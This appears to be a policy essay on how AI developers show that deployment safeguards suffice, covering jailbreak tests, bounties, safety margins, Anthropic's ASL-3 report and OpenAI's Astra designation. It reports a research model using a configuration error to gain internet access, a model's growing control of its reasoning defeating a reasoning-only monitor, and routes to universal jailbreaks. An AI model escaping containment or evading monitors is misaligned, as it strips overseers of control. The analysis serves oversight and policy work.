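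A checkpoint is much more similar to the final model than last year's model is, but later training can still change it. Astra's ability to control its reasoning grew, especially during reinforcement learning, the stage in which training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI had not seen this in earlier models. A test at the start of that stage would therefore have made the reasoning look more reliable than it was at the end.

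Small training runs can similarly stand in for a large one. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August 2026 while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and validate its safeguards. Of OpenAI's published steps, this comes closest to early proof, because the evidence was meant to arrive before the larger model existed. But small runs can't show how the safeguards would handle an ability that appears only at the larger scale, so the approach depends on no such ability appearing.

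### How large a margin?

Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins. A developer can add a margin to the capability threshold by preparing stronger safeguards before the model reaches it. The developer can also add a margin to the safeguard threshold by requiring better results than it thinks it needs.

A safety margin on capability has to be larger than the biggest jump between one test and the next. On one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol defeated one of 22 targets and Astra defeated ten. If a developer had set its capability threshold at ten targets and planned to start work on new safeguards at five, it would not have started after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra would have reached the threshold by the next test. Testing more often makes the jumps smaller. If Astra had taken eight times the effective compute of GPT-5.6 Sol and progress had been even,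 it would have defeated about four, seven and ten targets in tests after each doubling. The developer would then have started work one doubling before Astra reached the threshold. At a constant pace of training, the last doubling takes half of the run. That may be long enough to retrain a classifier, but probably not to invent one.

The biology test gives an idea of how much the safeguards themselves can change between models. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 94.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.7% with Astra, a factor of about 35. To allow for an equally large change for the worse, Heron's developer would have to show that attacks on Heron's predecessor succeed less than 0.003% of the time. That would take about 105,000 independent attempts without a success, instead of 2,995. This margin is probably larger than necessary, because OpenAI worked hard for that improvement and nobody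 is trying to make safeguards worse. But a developer that chooses a factor of two or three needs some evidence for it, and a handful of past models provides very little.

The monitor that read only the models' reasoning went from missing almost nothing to missing about nine cases in ten, a change no reasonable margin would have covered. A margin helps when the next model is somewhat harder to guard, but not when a safeguard stops working because the model has lost a property the safeguard relied on. To guard against that, the developer needs other safeguards that don't depend on the same property.

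### Which came first, the threshold or the evidence?

Two companies have declared that a model had reached, or might have reached, a threshold. The dates of those declarations can be compared with what the companies had already published about the safeguards.

| Declaration | Date | What the company had published by then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Results of attacks on prototype classifiers around an earlier model |
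| OpenAI treats a model as High in biology | July 2025 | An outline, in June, of the steps it was taking |
| OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | A statement, in December, that it was planning for that level |
| OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August 2026 | Tests of earlier models' safeguards, for the High level |
| OpenAI designates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity | 1 September 2026 | Accounts, in August, of new controls and further testing |

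Anthropic has the best claim to early evidence. It published results from its prototype early in 2025, more than three months before it activated ASL-3. But that prototype was too strict to sell, so the results didn't show whether the version used with Claude Opus 4 worked.

OpenAI's statements before the two High designations mostly described plans. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) reported that the company was training models to respond safely to harmful requests and would rely on layers of safeguards. These plans are useful evidence of preparation, but they don't show that the safeguards would work. Both companies may have had test results they did not publish.

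The declaration dates are also a poor guide to when a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed it. If the model was still below the threshold, tested safeguards were in place before the capability existed, at least for that model's successors. The declaration for Astra was late, because the model OpenAI was testing in early August was already at or very close to the threshold.

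### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It based this conclusion on evaluations from the previous few days. OpenAI then scaled up its safeguard tests, extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements.

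Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. If Astra was already Critical in early August, some of the work on it had been done without the controls that OpenAI now thought necessary. A rule that applies as soon as a model becomes Critical only works if the developer anticipates when that will happen.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, OpenAI confirmed the Critical level and said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The same post said the company was running a new wave of red-teaming. OpenAI released the model two days later, with a system card that reported the results. OpenAI therefore claimed the safeguards were sufficient before release and before any harm, but well after the model had the capability and apparently before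 testing was finished.

Some of the evidence came from past incidents. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used in its products at the time would have prevented this. In separate work on models that carry out long tasks, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases of misbehaviour under a new monitoring system and found that the system missed only a few actions, all of low severity. Such tests are useful for checking a fix, but they provide little evidence about a stronger model, which may fail in ways that no earlier model did.

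Biology offers a better chance of early proof because Astra is still below the Critical level on all four of OpenAI's current tests. The company is already writing threat scenarios, has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, and is listing possible safeguards. It has not yet reported any tests of those safeguards or a standard they would have to meet. It could set the standard and run the tests now, using available stand-ins and compliant models, and publish the results before a model reaches the Critical level.

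### Precaution and restricted release

Developers can avoid part of the forecasting problem by switching on stronger safeguards as soon as they can't rule out a dangerous capability. This shortens the time in which a dangerous model has weak safeguards. It also reduces the pressure to prove that the model has the capability, which is hard to measure, especially when the model refuses to answer test questions. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, but it scored 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI used the higher score and treats the model as High in biology, though it acknowledges that later laboratory trials might change this classification.

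Activating safeguards as a precaution can disrupt ordinary users' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Activating them early also doesn't make them more effective. If they let through one attack in 50, they will do so whether or not they were activated as a precaution. But early activation gives the developer time to test them in real use, perhaps on a model that isn't yet dangerous, so it is a good way to collect evidence for the next model.

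Restricted release limits who can use the dangerous abilities. OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. In a set of tasks that involved writing demonstration exploits, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. But these were straightforward requests, so the 2.4% doesn't show what somebody trying to evade the safeguards could get Astra to do.

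OpenAI gave everyone else the same underlying model behind stricter safeguards. A jailbreak of that general version could expose the abilities OpenAI had reserved for defenders, so OpenAI still needed to show that the general safeguards were sufficient. Restricting access replaces that proof only when the developer keeps the model itself from the public, as OpenAI later did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Even then, a trial with vetted users will quickly reveal false alarms but may reveal almost nothing about determined misuse, because vetted users are a poor sample of attackers.

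### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed instead that developers should have to make a safety case before continuing a large training run. By November the company said it had introduced its own safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. This is closer to the safety case Feakins and colleagues ask for, which begins with development.

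Its main advantage is that in each case the developer only has to argue that the model will stay within the tested range until the next review, rather than predict a whole generation of progress. The developer can also stop if the tests go badly. Such reviews might catch changes like Astra's during reinforcement learning in time, but they would have to be frequent. A company with a large and expensive run waiting also has the same incentive to approve it as a company close to a launch.

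The first restart shows how soon a judgement that safeguards are sufficient can need correcting. OpenAI resumed its large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of the new system and fixed the flaws they found.

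That was a failure of containment, and a safety case for continuing to train a model can be sound without showing anything about its release. During training, when no customer has access, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Afterwards it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on other controls. To count towards early proof of deployment safeguards, the review would also have to cover which safeguards the finished model will need, what tests on the latest checkpoint suggest about them, and what result would stop the run. Heron's developer could address these points halfway through training, when it would have a half-trained Heron to attack, but it would still have to repeat the attacks on the finished model.

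## What have developers published, and who has checked it?

Heron's developer could do all this work and still not convince outsiders, who would have only its word that the safeguards were good enough. To judge that claim, they would need to know how the developer had promised to decide whether safeguards were sufficient, and whether it kept to that process. Real developers publish these promises in frameworks. If they publish their reasoning, they do so in safeguards reports and system cards.

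### Twelve sets of promises

In SaferAI's December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored developers' promises on two relevant criteria: proof that deployment measures meet their thresholds (3.1.2.2) and a strong process for outsiders to verify this (3.1.2.3).

| Company | Proof | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 10% |
| Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon | 25% | 0% |
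| xAI, NVIDIA, Naver | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 25% |
| Magic, Cohere | 0% | 0% |

A score of 25% means that a company partially addressed the criterion, with few details. The six companies that scored 25% for proof each described a process that could produce evidence. Anthropic and Meta promised to stress-test their safeguards, though Meta promised this only for models it is not considering releasing. Amazon and Microsoft promised to evaluate their models again with the safeguards in place. Google DeepMind described an internal process for assessing the "effectiveness and limitations" of its mitigations, and OpenAI listed tests it might run but didn't commit to running them. A company could do any of these things and find that its safeguards don't work, so none of them counts as proof in advance.

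OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, each scored 25% for outside verification because they described optional external checks. Anthropic scored 10% for saying it would ask for outside input. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, but G42 still scored zero for proof, which is some evidence that the scorers didn't favour it.

Under SaferAI's scoring rules, a company with excellent outside verification could get full marks for its deployment measures without publishing any proof of its own. This makes sense, because publishing some of the evidence would help attackers, and a trusted verifier could examine it in private. But companies currently offer little proof and even less outside verification.

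Proof seems to be easier for security, where engineers can specify what an encryption program, for example, should do. Amazon scored 50% on the matching criterion for containment measures, partly because it uses formal methods, which check mathematically that software meets its specification. Developers of classifiers have to rely on testing because nobody can write a complete specification of a harmful conversation.

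The scores cover only what companies put in their frameworks, and their practice can be better or worse. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. Anthropic had published a long argument that its safeguards were sufficient, but Stelling and colleagues left it out because it was not part of the framework. They also scored whether a company described a process, not whether the process was good.

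The Future of Life Institute's later *AI Safety Index* (2026) reached a similar verdict. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B−, followed by OpenAI with a C+ and Google DeepMind with a C. The institute found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. It graded frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had started from different ideas of what a framework should contain.

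### Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and published its argument that they were sufficient. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an assessment that the company's policy required.

The policy said the safeguards had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic took this to mean that it had to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use such weapons, and put "significant obstacles" in their way. It declined to set a numerical target because there are no solid real-world statistics to base one on. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, for example as requiring safeguards to block every path to harm or be 100% effective, but rejected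 those readings as disproportionate. When Anthropic wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it says it aimed to end that.

This is a reasonable account of what the standard was for, but a standard can demand much more than "significant obstacles" without demanding perfection. Anthropic could have required that finding a universal jailbreak take a minimum number of expert hours, for instance. One part of the policy itself was stricter, requiring red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. This is stricter because a determined attacker can still have a good chance of getting past a significant obstacle.

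The argument then assumes that a novice trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. To get them, he would need either a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's answers mostly intact or a way around the safeguards altogether. Anthropic considers seven routes.

| Route to sustained help | Why Anthropic thinks the risk is low |
|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | Such jailbreaks are hard to discover, and Anthropic can fix them quickly |
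| A universal jailbreak the attacker finds himself | He would have to find it well before bounty hunters and everyone else |
| A universal jailbreak bought on the black market | The seller would have to keep it from anyone who might report it, and the buyer would risk detection |
| Misuse of a trusted customer's exemption | Anthropic vets and monitors these customers and looks for leaked credentials |
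| Theft of the weights by the attacker | Anthropic's security would stop most thieves |
| Use of weights that somebody else stole and shared | Anthropic would probably notice and act |
| Harmless-looking questions that add up to real help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to block these too |

Listing the routes lets a critic challenge each one separately. The last reason is the weakest because it describes what the classifiers are meant to do without showing that they do it. The argument about private jailbreaks depends on friendly testers doing a large share of all the searching. Anthropic's bounty paid up to $26,000, which the company calculates as $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find. Anthropic accepts that the bounty would lose its value if universal jailbreaks sold for more elsewhere, and it planned to watch black markets for signs of this.

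### The evidence behind it

Much of the testing by people was on classifiers other than the ones Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier system on the first question, but only four of them got past it on all eight. The questions were about chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic also warns that the deployed classifiers might be less robust because they were smaller and it had aimed for fewer false alarms.

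Anthropic used automated tests to compare the new system with an older one that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. When tested on successful attacks from an earlier bounty, the older system blocked 93.1% and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. In another test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 attacks, of which about 30 got through. These results are good evidence that the new classifiers stop old attacks at least as well as the previous ones did, but they don't show how long the new classifiers would withstand people who adapted to them.

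A bounty before the launch came closest to testing that. People attacked the new classifiers around Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a weaker model. This and other red-teaming turned up several jailbreaks that could extract relevant information. Most of them made the answers much worse, and Anthropic says it has effective fixes for all the weaknesses they revealed. But it doesn't say how many people took part in the bounty or how long it ran, so outsiders can assess this human testing less well than the rest, even though it was the most relevant to the release.

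Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that jailbreaks make answers worse. In the public challenge, successful jailbreaks scored about 69% as many points as the unguarded model over the eight questions. But Anthropic notes that testers moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so they may have been able to get better answers. Anthropic writes that the unguarded model's scores were "consistently much higher", but on one question the jailbroken answers scored higher, with 4.8 against the unguarded model's 4.4.

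Anthropic tested the claim more directly in an uplift trial, one of the few with all three groups needed to test safeguards. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience into groups of eight, and asked them to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak made by an expert. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, which did about equally well.

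The gap between the unguarded and guarded groups suggests that this jailbreak removed much of the model's usefulness. Technical problems may explain some of the gap, although Anthropic gave the guarded group an extra day to make up for them. The similarity between the guarded and internet groups shows much less. With eight people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one and a half times the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group vary. A jailbreak could therefore give substantial help that the trial fails to detect. Anthropic also cautions that the result may not apply to other jailbreaks.

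To support its claim that it can fix jailbreaks quickly, Anthropic used about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It had a language model write variations on the attacks in the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour, though putting a new classifier into use could take days. The share of advanced biology questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Splitting the attacks by date was a sensible way to simulate future attacks, but both halves came from the same exercise, and attackers who knew about the fix might change their methods more than those testers did.

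### One day in ten

Anthropic set no numerical target, but it forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. If each jailbreak lasted five days, the forecast would allow for roughly seven to fifteen a year.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how an attacker uses the model. Suppose a jailbreak is available on one day in ten, at regular intervals. An attacker who needs the model's help throughout an eight-week project would have it on only five or six days, and might well fail. But the safeguards would delay an attacker who could get everything he needed in one day by at most nine days.

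Anthropic recognises that someone might use a short period of access to make a plan and then carry it out alone. It says it has no confident view on how likely this is, and "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis. It argues that a person who spends months on a project is far more likely to benefit from continuing advice. That is plausible for novices, who run into problems they did not foresee. But the adequacy of one day in ten depends on this assumption, which Anthropic does not test in the report.

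Unlike most statements about safeguards, the forecast could be shown to be wrong. Anthropic could publish the number of days on which it knew of such a jailbreak, and outsiders could compare that number with the forecast. The count would miss jailbreaks that Anthropic had not heard about. It would also need to include days when the classifiers broke down, a failure that Anthropic says it would treat as similar to a jailbreak, but worse.

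### How the argument scores

SaferAI's criterion requires justification in advance, a predictable response and a test of sufficiency fixed beforehand. Anthropic did well on justification by industry standards. It named its measures, tested versions of them before release and explained how the results supported its conclusion. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to prepare the safeguards before it knew they were necessary, partly to start improving them. But it had no target for how much of each measure was enough.

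The response was less predictable. Anthropic promised to reassess its argument at least once a year, and to investigate and take "appropriate corrective action" within 30 days of learning about a change that could seriously weaken the argument. It listed possible actions, such as stronger classifiers or larger bounties, but described them as examples rather than commitments, so an outsider could not have known what Anthropic would do if jailbreaks had been available every other day.

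Anthropic only partly defined its test of sufficiency in advance. Its policy had listed seven criteria, including red-teaming, rapid repair and monitoring, but the company explained what the overall standard meant in the same report that announced it had met that standard. Even if Anthropic's interpretation is fair, it is less convincing because the company already knew the result.

Anthropic had been stricter about capability than about safeguards. When it announced the safeguards, it explained that its policy required the higher protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the capability threshold, so the protections applied if there was doubt. A similar rule for safeguards would have treated them as inadequate until tests showed that they were well above a stated minimum.

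Outsiders also couldn't check every step, because Anthropic kept private the details of its threat models and its account of how the safeguards work when other companies host its models. There are good reasons not to publish the most likely routes to a biological weapon. But the rest of the argument depends on Anthropic having identified those routes correctly, which the public has to take on trust. Anthropic consulted specialists from Deloitte and SecureBio about the threats, but the report includes no outside reviewer's opinion on whether the safeguards were sufficient.

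### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI based its case for releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on tests of the model itself, one advantage over much of Anthropic's evidence. OpenAI concluded that Astra's layers of protection together met its standard, which was to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also admitted that new searches had found further jailbreaks and that it was still testing its fixes when the model launched.

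Those admissions are valuable, but a developer whose testers have just found new ways through the safeguards also needs some reason to think that the undiscovered ones are few or hard to find. It would help to know how many expert hours passed between discoveries, and whether each took longer than the one before. Without a maximum tolerable failure rate, the discoveries could not show whether the safeguards were sufficient.

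OpenAI uses a procedure instead of a numerical test. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, staff write a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders. The leaders can make decisions without the group, but a committee of the board can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. This makes it fairly clear who decides, and SaferAI rated the advisory group the best of its kind in its comparison. However, the procedure doesn't specify what result would lead those people to decide against deployment. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leaders' power to override the group, which would strengthen the procedure but not clarify the standard.

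Google DeepMind's framework describes a safety case. The company sets critical capability levels, assesses how well its mitigations work, and may update both the mitigations and the safety case if monitoring after release suggests it should. This structure is good in principle because it connects a danger to an argument about the safeguards and keeps that argument open to revision. But Google DeepMind says only that it "may include" the measures, and it updates them only if it thinks this is necessary. An outsider who knew that a model had reached a critical level therefore still couldn't predict which safeguards it would get.

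By SaferAI's criterion, Google DeepMind has promised a process for justification but has not specified its response, while OpenAI has published more evidence about a particular model. Neither company has specified in advance what result would count as failure. Google DeepMind's written reasoning is more specific about security than about deployment, because it links recommended levels of protection against theft to explanations of what a thief could do with the model. Its case for deployment would be stronger if it also explained how many jailbreaks it could tolerate and why.

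### What happens if the proof fails

SaferAI also scored companies' promises to stop if they fail a test of sufficiency (criterion 2.2.4), because that is when the test matters most. Four companies' promises stood out, but each had a significant limit.

| Company | Promise SaferAI assessed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models, and withdraw a released model as a last resort | Weaker wording for decisions about deployment |
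| OpenAI | Halt further development at Critical capability thresholds | No promise to withdraw a released model |
| Meta | Stop development if mitigations fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | Shut down the relevant system temporarily | It "may" do so, if the risk is "material and unjustifiable" |

Stelling and colleagues write that all four scored 50%, but their results table lists Meta at 75% and OpenAI at 25%. Whichever figures are correct, none of the four promised unconditionally to keep a model off the market until its safeguards had passed a stated test. Meta's promise covers only attacks that its model would uniquely enable, so it would no longer apply if a competitor's model already enabled the same attack.

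SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic then described as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic moved away from promising to pause unilaterally. Whether it promises to delay a model now depends partly on how safe its competitors can show their models to be, so a failed test would not always have the same consequence.

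Anthropic defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by pointing out that the ASL-3 standard proved feasible and that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. This is an achievement, and early commitments probably contributed to it. But feasibility shows only that the company could put the safeguards in place, not that they kept the risk acceptable, so it is weak support for dropping a promise that mattered only if safeguards fell short.

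The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned promises to pause by themselves, some by making them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers thought this had undermined frameworks "across the board". By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development jointly with others. The institute notes that such a pause would require several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that others could verify. The proposals leave open what would trigger a pause and who would decide.

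Even a well-defined joint pause would be a poor substitute for a company's own promise. If testers found a universal jailbreak in Heron, its competitors would have no reason to stop work. The remedy would be to delay or restrict Heron, which its developer could do without anyone else's agreement.

Companies sometimes do more than they have promised. OpenAI paused a large training run in August 2026 and later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. These decisions show that a developer can stop when it is worried enough. They are less useful for predicting the next decision, because the company chose when to stop and the conditions for starting again.

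### Who checks the safeguards?

The British and American governments' testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, have the skills to challenge a developer's claims, and AISI has repeatedly found jailbreaks that other testers missed. Their access has varied. AISI could attack the safeguards that Claude Fable 5 launched with, but only for a couple of days. With more time, it might have found a more reliable attack or shown that there wasn't an easy one.

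The results of these tests are also hard for the public to use. AISI's report on trends doesn't name the systems AISI broke, so readers can't compare the results with any company's claims. Anthropic reported CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards to the public. It may have done so accurately, but readers would want to know what CAISI tested, for how long, and whether it had reservations.

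Frameworks offer little protection against selective reporting. All twelve companies in SaferAI's assessment scored 0% on the criterion for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings (3.2.3.2). When no critical report appears, outsiders therefore can't tell whether the testers found nothing serious or weren't free to publish, though the scores don't show that any company has suppressed a report. A tester who needs the company's permission to examine its next model may also be reluctant to embarrass it.

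Developers could let others repeat their tests instead. Anthropic scored 50% for outside replication of safeguard tests because it committed to sharing its evaluation materials. OpenAI scored 25% for promising to work with outside testers if it considers this necessary and good testing is available. A company can't simply publish its test questions and successful jailbreaks for biological weapons, but it could give them to a government institute, which could run them on the released model and report how many of the jailbreaks still worked.

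G42 promised a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor working under that limit could confirm that staff wrote a safeguards report and that the right people approved it without anyone trying a jailbreak, so the review would not verify that the safeguards work. It is still worth doing, because a company that skips its own procedures probably can't be relied on for much else.

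Embedded evaluators might close some of these gaps. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so regardless of what other companies did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could in principle read the unredacted threat models, watch the tests as well as see the results, and notice if a company changed its pass mark after a failure. They could also start before a model reached a capability threshold, when most outside testers have nothing to test.

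The pledge's effect will depend on its terms. For outside verification of safeguards, Stelling and colleagues look for a structured process, an explanation of how the company chooses experts and guarantees their independence, and published reports with sensitive details removed. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss, or who needs its approval to publish, would be closer to a well-informed employee than to an independent reviewer. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its assumptions, so it would help to rotate them and to keep commissioning outside tests. Evaluators would still need a threshold for sufficient safeguards, because without one even an independent evaluator can report only her own opinion of what is enough.

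### What the law asks for

The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to argue that their safeguards are sufficient. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. For each model covered, they must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, including the safety margin. Their safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. The Code largely leaves it to the company to propose the level of acceptable risk, but the regulator can question the company's argument.

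California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. A large developer has to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews, before deployment, whether its mitigations are adequate, and how it uses third parties to assess them. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. But it doesn't define adequate mitigations, so a developer could comply by describing a weak test and then carrying it out.

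Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. How much they reveal about safeguards will depend on whether auditors test the safeguards or only check that the company followed its own rules. If auditors only check the rules, a company whose framework promised an attack success rate below 0.1% could fail, while one that promised "appropriate safeguards" would almost certainly pass.
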